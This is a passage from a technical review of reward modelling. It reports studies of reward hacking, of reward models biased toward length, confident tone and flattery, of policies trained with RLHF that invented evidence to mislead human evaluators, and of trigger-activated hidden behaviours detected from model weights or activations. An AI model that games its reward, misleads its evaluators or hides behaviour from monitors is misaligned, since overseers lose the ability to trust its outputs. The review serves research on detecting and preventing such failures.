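The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known rewards. For a policy that had learned to write too much, the method flagged 22 features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restating the same point, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padded lists. For a policy that refused too often, it flagged 19, including stock refusals, hedges and safety phrases. The flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC (the chance that a hacked response looks more suspicious than a normal one) of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the training reward. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless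 requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

These results are good, though the base model, Llama 2, is old. The main limit is step 4, because someone has to know what the hacking looks like before the method can find its features. These are also features of the reconstruction, and many reward functions could explain the same change in behavior.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models that score mathematical reasoning one step at a time. One of these models gave 0.973 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Song and colleagues found features that were more active on high-scoring wrong steps, then averaged each step's score over the values those features usually take. Using the adjusted scores to choose among candidate solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition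 problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school problems). But the adjustment lowered the scores of the known bad steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step that scored 0.973 would typically still score highly.

### How an accurate reward model can teach the wrong behavior

A common way to check a reward model is to measure how often it correctly predicts choices it was not trained on. Tien and colleagues show that this check can reveal little. They used three simulated tasks with known true rewards, in which a robot moved its arm to a target, fed a patient with a spoon, or scratched an itch on a patient's arm. They generated runs by adding random actions to an expert policy, used the true reward to label which run in each pair was better, and trained reward models on 52,326 of these comparisons. The models' inputs were low-level measurements such as positions, joint angles and speeds,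 and included everything needed to infer the true reward. They then trained a policy on each learned reward for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the failing policy folded the arm up and spun it very fast. The learned reward gave this policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the problem was not simply a failure to learn.

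The true reward for reaching does not depend on joint angles or angular velocities. In the training runs, however, high speed went with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned this correlation. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test runs came from the same source as the training runs, which contained hardly any fast spinning. Suppose the learned score includes the term 0.05 × speed. If speeds in two test runs differ by 2, the term shifts the comparison by only 0.1, which rarely changes which run scores higher. If a policy learns to spin at a speed of 200, the term adds 10 and outweighs the rest of the score. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance got worse almost linearly with the number left in.

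Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was relevant to the task. In most runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. As a result, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's face and kept moving it toward the back of the head.

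Leaving out a relevant input was even worse. In a separate feeding test, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot delivered the spoon but spilled the food. A policy that also couldn't see the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the drop came from the reward model's missing input rather than the policy's.

### Length, format and flattery

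For language reward models, the equivalent of spinning fast is writing at length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school math problem in a set, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

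None of the five reward models judged correct answers equally well regardless of length. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

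Hedging had a more consistent effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

Some of these biases are easy to remove from the hidden layer. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden vectors of padded answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. Replacing an answer's hidden vector h with h − (p·h)p then removes the component of h along p. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2.

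Removing a single direction did not work for flattery, or for model style, a bias in which a response's score depends on how closely it resembles a particular language model's writing. The proposed explanation is that these traits are correlated with real quality and with each other in preference data, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias. An unwanted trait that has its own direction in a space nobody chose is therefore fairly easy to remove once someone has found that direction, but not every unwanted trait has one.

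Evidence on flattery also depends on how one measures it. Agreement was the concept that Nadaf's Skywork model rewarded most, yet the model strongly penalized sycophantic responses when tested on two pairs of examples. ArmoRM penalized them too. Skywork penalized formatting while ArmoRM rewarded it, again on two pairs. Samples this small can do little more than suggest what to investigate. *SteerRM* (2026) addresses the formatting problem with sparse autoencoders. It compares versions of a response that differ in surface format, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them in an existing reward model without retraining it.

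### Answers that look right

Anyone who checks can see an output's length and format, but it is harder to notice when the policy changes what the evaluators believe. An early example is the robot hand of Christiano and colleagues, which only seemed to be holding its object. The evaluators made wrong comparisons because they saw a flat view, and a better reward model would have learned the same mistake more accurately. Adding white lines fixed the problem by changing what the evaluators could see, without changing the reward model.

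Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in text. In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For 250 questions per task, evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

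The researchers trained the reading model on two learned rewards, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. The programming reward was simpler. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, which mimics how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluator error, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
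| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less, while the programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

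For a while, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the standard evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The policy received the story cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so it often had no real supporting text to quote.

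Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, used a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as it had originally. The missing story therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain the original decline. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

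The human measurements still show that people can become worse at judging a model as it trains, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. They also show that raw outputs can be an insufficient description, because each response was complete but its correctness depended on a story outside it. This is an example, in ordinary code, of the theorem about indistinguishable descriptions.

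More recent experiments find similar effects with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. It read each question and solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The reward rose during training, but accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The judge was worse at math, solving about 67% of the problems when asked to do them itself. Missing context can't be the explanation, because the judge saw the whole problem.

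*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that persuasive language can sway an AI judge even when no model has been trained against it. Across six math benchmarks, adding such language to wrong solutions raised their scores by up to 8% on average, and prompts meant to counter the effect did not remove it.

### Do larger models, ensembles or more data solve this?

Larger or better-trained reward models can still have these faults, though size does matter to some extent. Kenton and colleagues found that an even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, so a stronger one presumably delays it. But Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward network did not reliably produce a better policy, and Hwang and colleagues found that larger judges were not substantially harder to persuade. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies AI judges that compare an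 answer with a reference solution, reports that mid-sized judges may offer a better balance of accuracy and robustness than larger ones. If developers use the previous generation of models to judge the next, even a large judge will also always be a generation behind the model it judges.

Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. With m models the average is

(1/m) Σ (wᵢ·hᵢ + bᵢ)

which is still one list of weights applied to one long hidden vector, made by joining the m separate ones. The space gets bigger, but still nobody has chosen it. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models and keeps those they share. On Nadaf's small samples, Skywork and ArmoRM lean in opposite directions on confidence and formatting, so a combination might do better than either. But all five of the models that Fein and colleagues tested favored flat wrong answers over hedged ones, and averaging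 five such models leaves the bias in place. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble would help only if at least one member catches the fault.

Another option is to give the judge more to read. Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. When the judge read these critiques, its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer until the critic convinced the judge on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge was biased toward long text. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped.

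More input isn't always better, though. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that removing the question from the judge's prompt significantly reduced the number of wrong answers the judge accepted, presumably because the reference solution was enough and the question was a distraction.

The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only 324 runs, since that is exactly the number of pairs 324 runs can form. The 1,770 test comparisons in the same study are likewise all the pairs among 60 runs. The reward models had therefore probably seen the same few hundred runs many times over, all of them noisy versions of one expert. More comparisons of this kind would not have included a spinning arm. On the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Adding one hand-made input that recorded whether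 the robot had just scratched successfully did help. A penalty for straying from the training data made things worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

Training data aimed at a known weakness works better, but someone has to discover the weakness first. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes superficial patterns that lead judges to accept wrong answers, and adding examples of them to the training data substantially reduced the problem. The curated data used to train the newer reward models also removed the preference for long answers, though it introduced a preference for short ones.

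## Can a policy be judged from its weights or internal activity?

A reward model that reads outputs depends on which runs someone chose to record. The weights determine what the policy would do in any situation, including untested ones, so they contain complete information about the policy itself, but that information is hard to extract.

### Predicting a policy's return from its weights

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts a policy's return. An ordinary value function is specific to one policy, so it goes out of date whenever training changes that policy. A parameter-based value function V(θ) takes a policy's weights θ as input and predicts the return of any policy with the same architecture. In the notation of the first section, φ is the weights and g is V.

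Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, describe the training loop:

1. Add a little random noise to the policy's weights and run the altered policy once.
2. Store the altered weights together with the return.
3. Adjust V to reduce the squared error (V(θ) − return)² on the stored pairs.
4. Move the policy's weights in the direction that raises V(θ), then start again.

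Step 4 uses V the way other training methods use a reward model. But V learns from measured returns, so these experiments test how well a description of a policy predicts a known reward, not whether it captures what people want.

Raw weights make a poor input because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. Take a controller with one input s and two hidden units, whose action is

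v₁·tanh(w₁s) + v₂·tanh(w₂s)

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) = (1, 3, 2, 5) and (3, 1, 5, 2) give the same sum in a different order, so they define the same policy. Their average, (2, 2, 3.5, 3.5), defines another. At s = 0.1, both orderings give an action of about 1.66 and the average gives 1.38. Distance in weight space is therefore a bad guide to difference in behavior.

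One layer of 64 hidden units has 64! equivalent orderings, or about 10⁸⁹, and a second layer of the same size squares that number. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* that rescaling the weights produces even more equivalent copies. V would have to learn to give all of them the same prediction from a training set that will almost never contain two copies of the same policy.

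Some networks treat reordered units as equivalent by construction, and *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) lists several. But small changes in the weights can also transform behavior. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a controller that never got a simulated car up its hill. One of the model's edits changed 1.5% of the weights and raised the success rate from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes.

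### Policy fingerprints

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem in *Policy Evaluation Networks* by describing a policy through its outputs in a few test situations. They call this description a fingerprint.

1. Create K made-up states filled with random numbers. These are the probing states.
2. Feed each probing state to the policy and record the action it gives, or the probability of each action.
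3. Join the K answers into one vector, which is the fingerprint.
4. Use a small network to predict the policy's return from the fingerprint.
5. Compare the prediction with the measured return, and adjust both the network and the probing states to reduce the error.

Step 5 also changes the probing states, which drift toward situations where a policy's action is a good predictor of how well it will do. Faccio and colleagues compare this to a teacher who learns which questions to ask as well as how to mark the answers. One can then improve a policy without running it in the environment, by changing its weights so that its actions in the probing states lead to a higher predicted performance.

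Harb and colleagues first tried this on CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They generated 1,000 random policies, ran each 100 times, and threw out every policy with an average return above 30 (the maximum was 100), so any better policy had to come from the evaluator's predictions. For policies with a single layer, raw weights and fingerprints worked about equally well and led to returns of around 70. The two inputs are mathematically equivalent for these policies, because the evaluator's first layer can do the same multiplication as a set of probing states.

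For policies with a hidden layer of 30 units, raw weights did not work. A fingerprint of 40 numbers from 20 probing states led to near-optimal policies from all five starting points. On Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward, Harb and colleagues again used 20 probing states, and the best policy reached a return of about 250. All five policies beat the published scores of three standard algorithms, though those algorithms do unusually badly on Swimmer because they discount later rewards. The Swimmer data came from 2,000 policies run 500 times each, or a million episodes.

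Faccio and colleagues put fingerprints into the training loop above, so the evaluator and the policy improve together. Each policy had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 70,000 weights, whereas a Swimmer policy's fingerprint has 400 numbers with 200 probing states. The method beat DDPG, a standard algorithm, on every simulated robot they tried except HalfCheetah and Walker. They then tested how few probing states were enough.

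| Task | Probing states | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 10 | 82.5% test accuracy |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 50 | 87% test accuracy |
| Swimmer | 5 | Return of 314 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 5 | Return of 2,790 |
| Walker (a two-legged robot) | At least 50 | Return above 2,000 |

In the digit task, the policy is an image classifier and the probing states are images. These images started as noise and came to look like digits, although the evaluator never received a labeled image. In a separate test, an evaluator trained only on classifiers that were at most 12% accurate guided a new classifier to about 65% accuracy.

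Fingerprints also don't depend on the policy's architecture. A policy with no hidden layers, trained using an evaluator that had learned from the large Swimmer networks, reached a return of 345. The best network in the evaluator's training data had earned 360. Faccio and colleagues also recorded a near-optimal Swimmer policy's actions in three of the learned probing states and trained a new network to copy only those actions. It earned 355, against 364 for the original. In Hopper, five states were enough for a return of 2,200.

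### What a fingerprint misses

A fingerprint is a learned behavior descriptor. Reordering the policy's hidden units leaves it unchanged because the actions stay the same. So a method meant to judge a policy by its weights ends up judging it by its behavior, although in made-up situations instead of real runs. Most descriptors in quality-diversity (QD) research don't measure quality, which is scored separately, but a fingerprint's probing states are fitted to predict the return.

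Two policies that act alike in every probing state have the same fingerprint, even if they act differently elsewhere. If the owner is at home in all 200 probing states, a vacuum robot that pushes dirt under the rug only when the house is empty gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical robot that never does. Training won't remove this behavior either. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* explains that the evaluator's gradient points only toward weight changes that alter the probing actions.

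In principle, step 5 could move a probing state to the empty house. But if the robot cheats in one run out of a thousand, and cheating lowers that run's return by 50 points, its average return falls by only 0.05. Using a probing state to detect the cheating would therefore do little to improve the fit to average return.

In the three-state Swimmer experiment, one new network, trained on three actions, filled in the rest of its behavior well. Other networks could agree on those three actions and behave terribly everywhere else, so the experiment doesn't show that a few states reveal everything about a policy. Faccio and colleagues acknowledge that different policies may need different probing states and suggest generating them as needed or drawing them from the agent's own experience.

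### Reading a language model's weights

For a language model, a fingerprint would be its answers to a fixed list of prompts. It would miss a behavior that appears only after a secret phrase, unless the phrase was on the list. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a behavior can be detected from the weights.

They made 4,760 altered versions of a model. Each version had a favorite topic, such as basketball, and brought it up only if the user's message began with a code that started with the right three digits. They used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes an altered model describe its own alteration. Then they added the adapter to the other 100 and asked each what topic it had been trained on. An AI judge scored the answers out of 5.

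| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the altered model directly | 1.21 |
| Ask it 20 ordinary questions and guess from the answers | 1.38 |
| Add the adapter, then ask | 4.76 |

A fingerprint misses behavior that appears only after a trigger. On this behavior, the adapter did about as well as someone who knows the trigger code and asks 20 questions with it. It still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

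The method has two serious limits. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that finding the input that sets off a behavior may be much harder than finding the behavior, just as working out a password is harder than seeing what a password check can return. The adapters also failed to generalize to other kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained for that purpose. It is also unclear whether the adapter reads weights at all, since it runs inside the altered model and may be reading the internal activity that the altered weights produce.

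Chen and colleagues attempted a broader version. Their Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B. They add a weight change to it, ask a general question such as what it has just learned, and train it to describe the change correctly. A quarter of the training cases contain either random noise or no change, to teach the Reader not to invent an answer. On changes that were not in its training data, at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 16% of behaviors and 2% of facts, which is far too unreliable for an audit.

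The Reader can also work as a reward model over weights. For a description b of the desired behavior, the score of a weight change δ is

log P(b | Reader + δ)

the log-probability that the Reader would describe the change as b. Chen and colleagues used the gradient of this score to choose which 0.5% of weight rows to delete from the original model. When b described maintaining safety, refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When it described relaxing refusals, they fell to 55.4%. So the score carries some usable information about behavior even though the Reader's own descriptions are usually wrong.

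A general-purpose model can sometimes read weights without any special training. Kundu's study repeated experiments that another team had run with GPT-6 Astra, this time giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as text or as arrays in a coding environment. The results were mixed:

- **Atari games:** Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts on four game-playing policies. It found which bytes of the console's memory mattered most to the policy, then recalled from published notes what those bytes store. It never recognized Ms. Pac-Man.
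- **Simple control tasks:** in the first version of the test, Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because the network had as many inputs and outputs as that task. Only seven of the 28 were LunarLander policies.
- **Training language:** Claude said "English" in all 15 attempts on small text models, though two of the three models had learned Python or romanized Japanese. In the same attempts it always found the component that copies repeated text.
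- **Flattery:** Claude picked the sycophantic model out of a pair in six of six attempts. There were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Claude also recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't making up every answer. But on the control tasks and the training language, Claude based its answers largely on what such networks usually do. A reward model that did the same would score a policy by its resemblance to familiar ones. The flattery test was also easy, because the sycophantic models agreed with the user's suggestion every time. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra failed the equivalent test in all four attempts, although Kundu may have given Claude more of the model to work with.

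One obstacle is the amount of calculation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict a small transformer's output from its raw weights, but the model could not learn to combine several multiplications and nonlinear steps in one pass. The method therefore uses ordinary code for the steps that involve no weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that this method is up to 99% accurate on held-out cases. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tests language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks. It separates the effect of calculation from that of access to the weights by giving the models a calculator in some conditions and withholding the weights in others.

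Other work looks for suspicious changes without describing them in words. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyzes weight differences to monitor fine-tuned language models when their training data is unavailable. Together, these methods make weights a plausible place to look for a known kind of hidden behavior, especially when the auditor has the original model for comparison. However, a reward model has to rank thousands of slightly different policies correctly, and none of these methods has come close to doing that on a full-sized language model.

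### Rewards from a probe

Internal activity is easier to interpret than weights because it comes from a particular run. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's hidden vectors, can estimate whether the network is processing a harmful request or stating something false. In this section the hidden vectors come from the policy or a copy of it, whereas the previous section discussed the reward model's own features.

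Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Checking claims properly is expensive, because a strong model has to search the web for each one. They do it for a sample and train probes to predict the verdicts:

1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picks out each checkable claim and searches the web to see whether it holds up.
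2. One probe learns to locate claims in the text, and another learns to estimate the chance that a claim is false.
3. When that chance is high, the policy gets the claim back in a separate conversation and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Gemini grades a sample of these replies. Two more probes learn to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards each reply with the reading of the relevant probe, multiplied by scores for being legible and on topic.

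In step 5, the probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the policy's reply. The reward therefore depends only on the text, so strictly speaking this method judges outputs. Unlike training an ordinary reward model, it leaves the hidden layers unchanged and fits only a small probe on top. Prasad and colleagues argue that this leaves fewer ways to fit the labels wrongly and requires less data.

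The hidden vectors seem to contain information that is missing from the model's written output. When the researchers generated 256 candidate replies per false claim and used the probes to pick the best, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the same candidates in words.

The complete system, choosing the best of 32 replies each time, reduced false claims by 58%. The reduction has three parts.

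| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

Only the first part shows up when the trained policy writes on its own. The other 48 points require the probes to keep running while the policy answers. Much of the gain doesn't need reinforcement learning, since the original Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. With corrections inserted, about 85% of the claims the monitoring flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false claims.

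Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,064. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, or 90 times less.

The trained policy averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original 63.6, so claiming less doesn't explain why the trained policy made fewer false claims. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, but this 7% drop is too small to account for the 58% reduction in false claims. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so their general quality hardly changed.

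Gemini graded the evaluation and also produced the probes' training labels, using much the same procedure for both. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to guard against this. They also report that repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer incoherent.

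Rewarding a probe's reading can make the probe less reliable, because training may improve the reading without improving the behavior it stands for. The frozen copy partly protects against this, since the policy can change the activity that the reward depends on only by writing different text. The probes also ranked replies about equally well when they ran on the trained policy's own activity. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct mistakes was easier than evading the probe, but they accept that this could change with more training.

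### Rewarding attention patterns

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, reward the current policy for its own internal activity. Their Attention Process Reward Model has about 46 million parameters and takes as input the policy's final hidden vectors and attention maps. The maps record how much weight the policy gives each earlier word when it processes a word.

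Han and colleagues start from what they call textual reward aliasing, in which different internal processes produce the same text and so get the same reward. In a transformer, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, and different weights can give the same average. If three earlier words have the values 0, 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the middle word gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the outer two. Han and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist whenever the text is long enough compared with the size of the vectors.

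The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the difference matters. If two attention patterns give the same average, everything the network computes from that average is also the same. A reward that distinguishes the patterns could be like one that distinguishes two orderings of the same hidden units. Such a reward would be useful only if the patterns led to different behavior on other problems, which the proof doesn't cover.

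The training labels have a similar gap. For each math problem, the policy writes several solutions, and a checker marks whether each final answer is right. The reward model learns to score a correct solution's activity at least 0.2 above an incorrect one's, using the loss

max(0, 0.2 − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two scores. A second, much smaller term teaches it to score real attention maps above scrambled ones. No pair in this training compares sound reasoning with a lucky guess that reached the same answer. Any preference for sound reasoning has to come from its association with correct answers.

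The reward model does use attention: on Qwen3-4B it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 85.3% of the time, but only 75.7% when the attention information was shuffled. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives its usual reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus if its activity scores above the average for that problem. Across five combinations of model and training method, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. The average success rate per attempt rose less. With GRPO, a common training method, it went from 33.4% to 34.8% on the smaller model and from 45.5% to 45.7% on the larger. The largest gains were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.67 points there means two more problems solved.

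To check whether the scores reflect the quality of the reasoning, Han and colleagues compared them with ratings from another language model. Among correct solutions, the correlations were 0.399 and 0.355 on the two policies. After accounting for the problem, the correctness of the answer and the length of the solution, the scores explained about another 2% of the variation in the ratings. Internal activity therefore predicts something about the text beyond its length and final answer. Because the rater judged the written solutions, the comparison can't show that the activity reveals reasoning the text hides.

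Because the policy's activity changes during training, Han and colleagues periodically refit their reward model on new solutions. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* avoids the need to refit, but it ignores what happens inside the current policy. Refitting can only fix problems that show up in the labels, which measure whether answers are correct. If the policy learned to raise the internal score without answering correctly, new labels would tend to fix this, but they would not fix a habit of reaching correct answers by bad reasoning.

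### Detecting reward hacking from activity

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, use internal activity only to raise a warning. They fine-tuned each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately on ordinary instructions and on examples of reward hacking. At several layers, a sparse autoencoder breaks the activity at each word into features, and a linear classifier estimates which kind of training produced them. The monitor averages these estimates over the words and then over the layers, and reports reward hacking if the result is at least 0.5.

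They tested the monitor on previously unseen models whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its average reading rose with the share of hacking examples, though less steadily for Qwen than for Llama and Falcon. To check its judgments of individual answers, they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. For the models with some hacking data, the F1 score (which combines the share of hacks the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right) ranged from 0.760 to 0.961.

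The signal also changed as a model reasoned. In Llama it was strongest early on and then faded, so a monitor that checked only the final words could miss it at its strongest. In Qwen it grew toward the end. In some of the models trained on only 5% or 10% hacking data, the signal was stronger when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

Agreement with GPT-4o is a strange test for a method meant to catch hacking that doesn't show in outputs. GPT-4o judges the text of the answer, so if the monitor correctly detects a hack that leaves no trace there, it counts as a false alarm. The labels for Wilhelm and colleagues' classifiers also record which dataset a model learned from, not whether it was hacking at a given word, so the classifiers may partly be detecting the style of that dataset.

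No policy was trained against this monitor, so the results don't show whether it would remain reliable if used as a reward. Reading a model's activity also can't cover situations that never come up. If a model misbehaves only after a three-digit code and nobody types the code, its activity will probably look as ordinary as its answers.

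## What have hand-designed descriptors revealed and hidden?

Weights and internal activity consist of thousands or billions of numbers. A hand-designed behavior descriptor usually has only a few, such as where a robot stopped or how long each foot touched the ground. Quality-diversity (QD) researchers have sometimes tried several descriptors on the same task, so we can see what difference the choice made.

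### The deceptive maze

The classic test is a simulated maze in which Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that turn a small robot's sensor readings into movement. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more show roughly where the goal lies. The robot has a fixed time to get within five units of the goal. Several dead ends lead toward the goal, so a robot that drives into one can finish closer to the goal than a robot that has made a good start on the real route.

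Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which networks to copy and mutate. The usual way is to choose the robots that finish closest to the goal. A control method chose at random. Novelty search, the method they were testing, uses the robot's final position as its descriptor and gives robot x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest descriptors among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The formula doesn't mention the goal. A robot scores well by stopping where few others have stopped.

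| Robots chosen for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two walls removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novel final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not run |

On the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. The robots got stuck in dead ends because they had to move away from the goal to get out. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once a few robots have stopped there, but it still rewards unvisited positions, including those along the route to the goal. On the medium maze, novelty search and selection for closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations (18,274 on average, against 56,334).

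The last column shows how much this success depended on the maze. With two outer walls removed, a robot could drive off into empty space, where each small change in heading led to a new final position. Robots could therefore earn novelty without learning to navigate. This is a mild case of descriptor gaming, since a new final position no longer indicated navigation skill as it had in the enclosed maze.

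### Which differences are worth keeping?

A robot's final position doesn't include its route, so a robot that drives straight to a corner has the same descriptor as one that crosses the maze twice before stopping in that corner. Lehman and Stanley left out the route on purpose because they cared only about where the robot ended up. They then used the hard maze to test descriptors that recorded more or less information than final position.

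| Descriptor | Result in the hard maze |
| --- | --- |
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, after 35,109 evaluations on average |
| Position at 200 moments (400 numbers) | No significant loss of performance |
| Final square on a four-by-four grid | Solved after 117,107 evaluations on average, with restarts |
| Final distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

Which behaviors share a descriptor value matters more than how many do. The grid has only 16 possible values, and it slowed the search by a factor of about three. Distance from the goal can take far more values, yet it did much worse. A grid square groups robots that stopped near one another, while distance groups all robots that stopped on the same circle around the goal. A robot stuck in a dead end can therefore have the same descriptor as one halfway along the real route, and if the search finds the dead end first,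 the robot on the real route no longer looks new.

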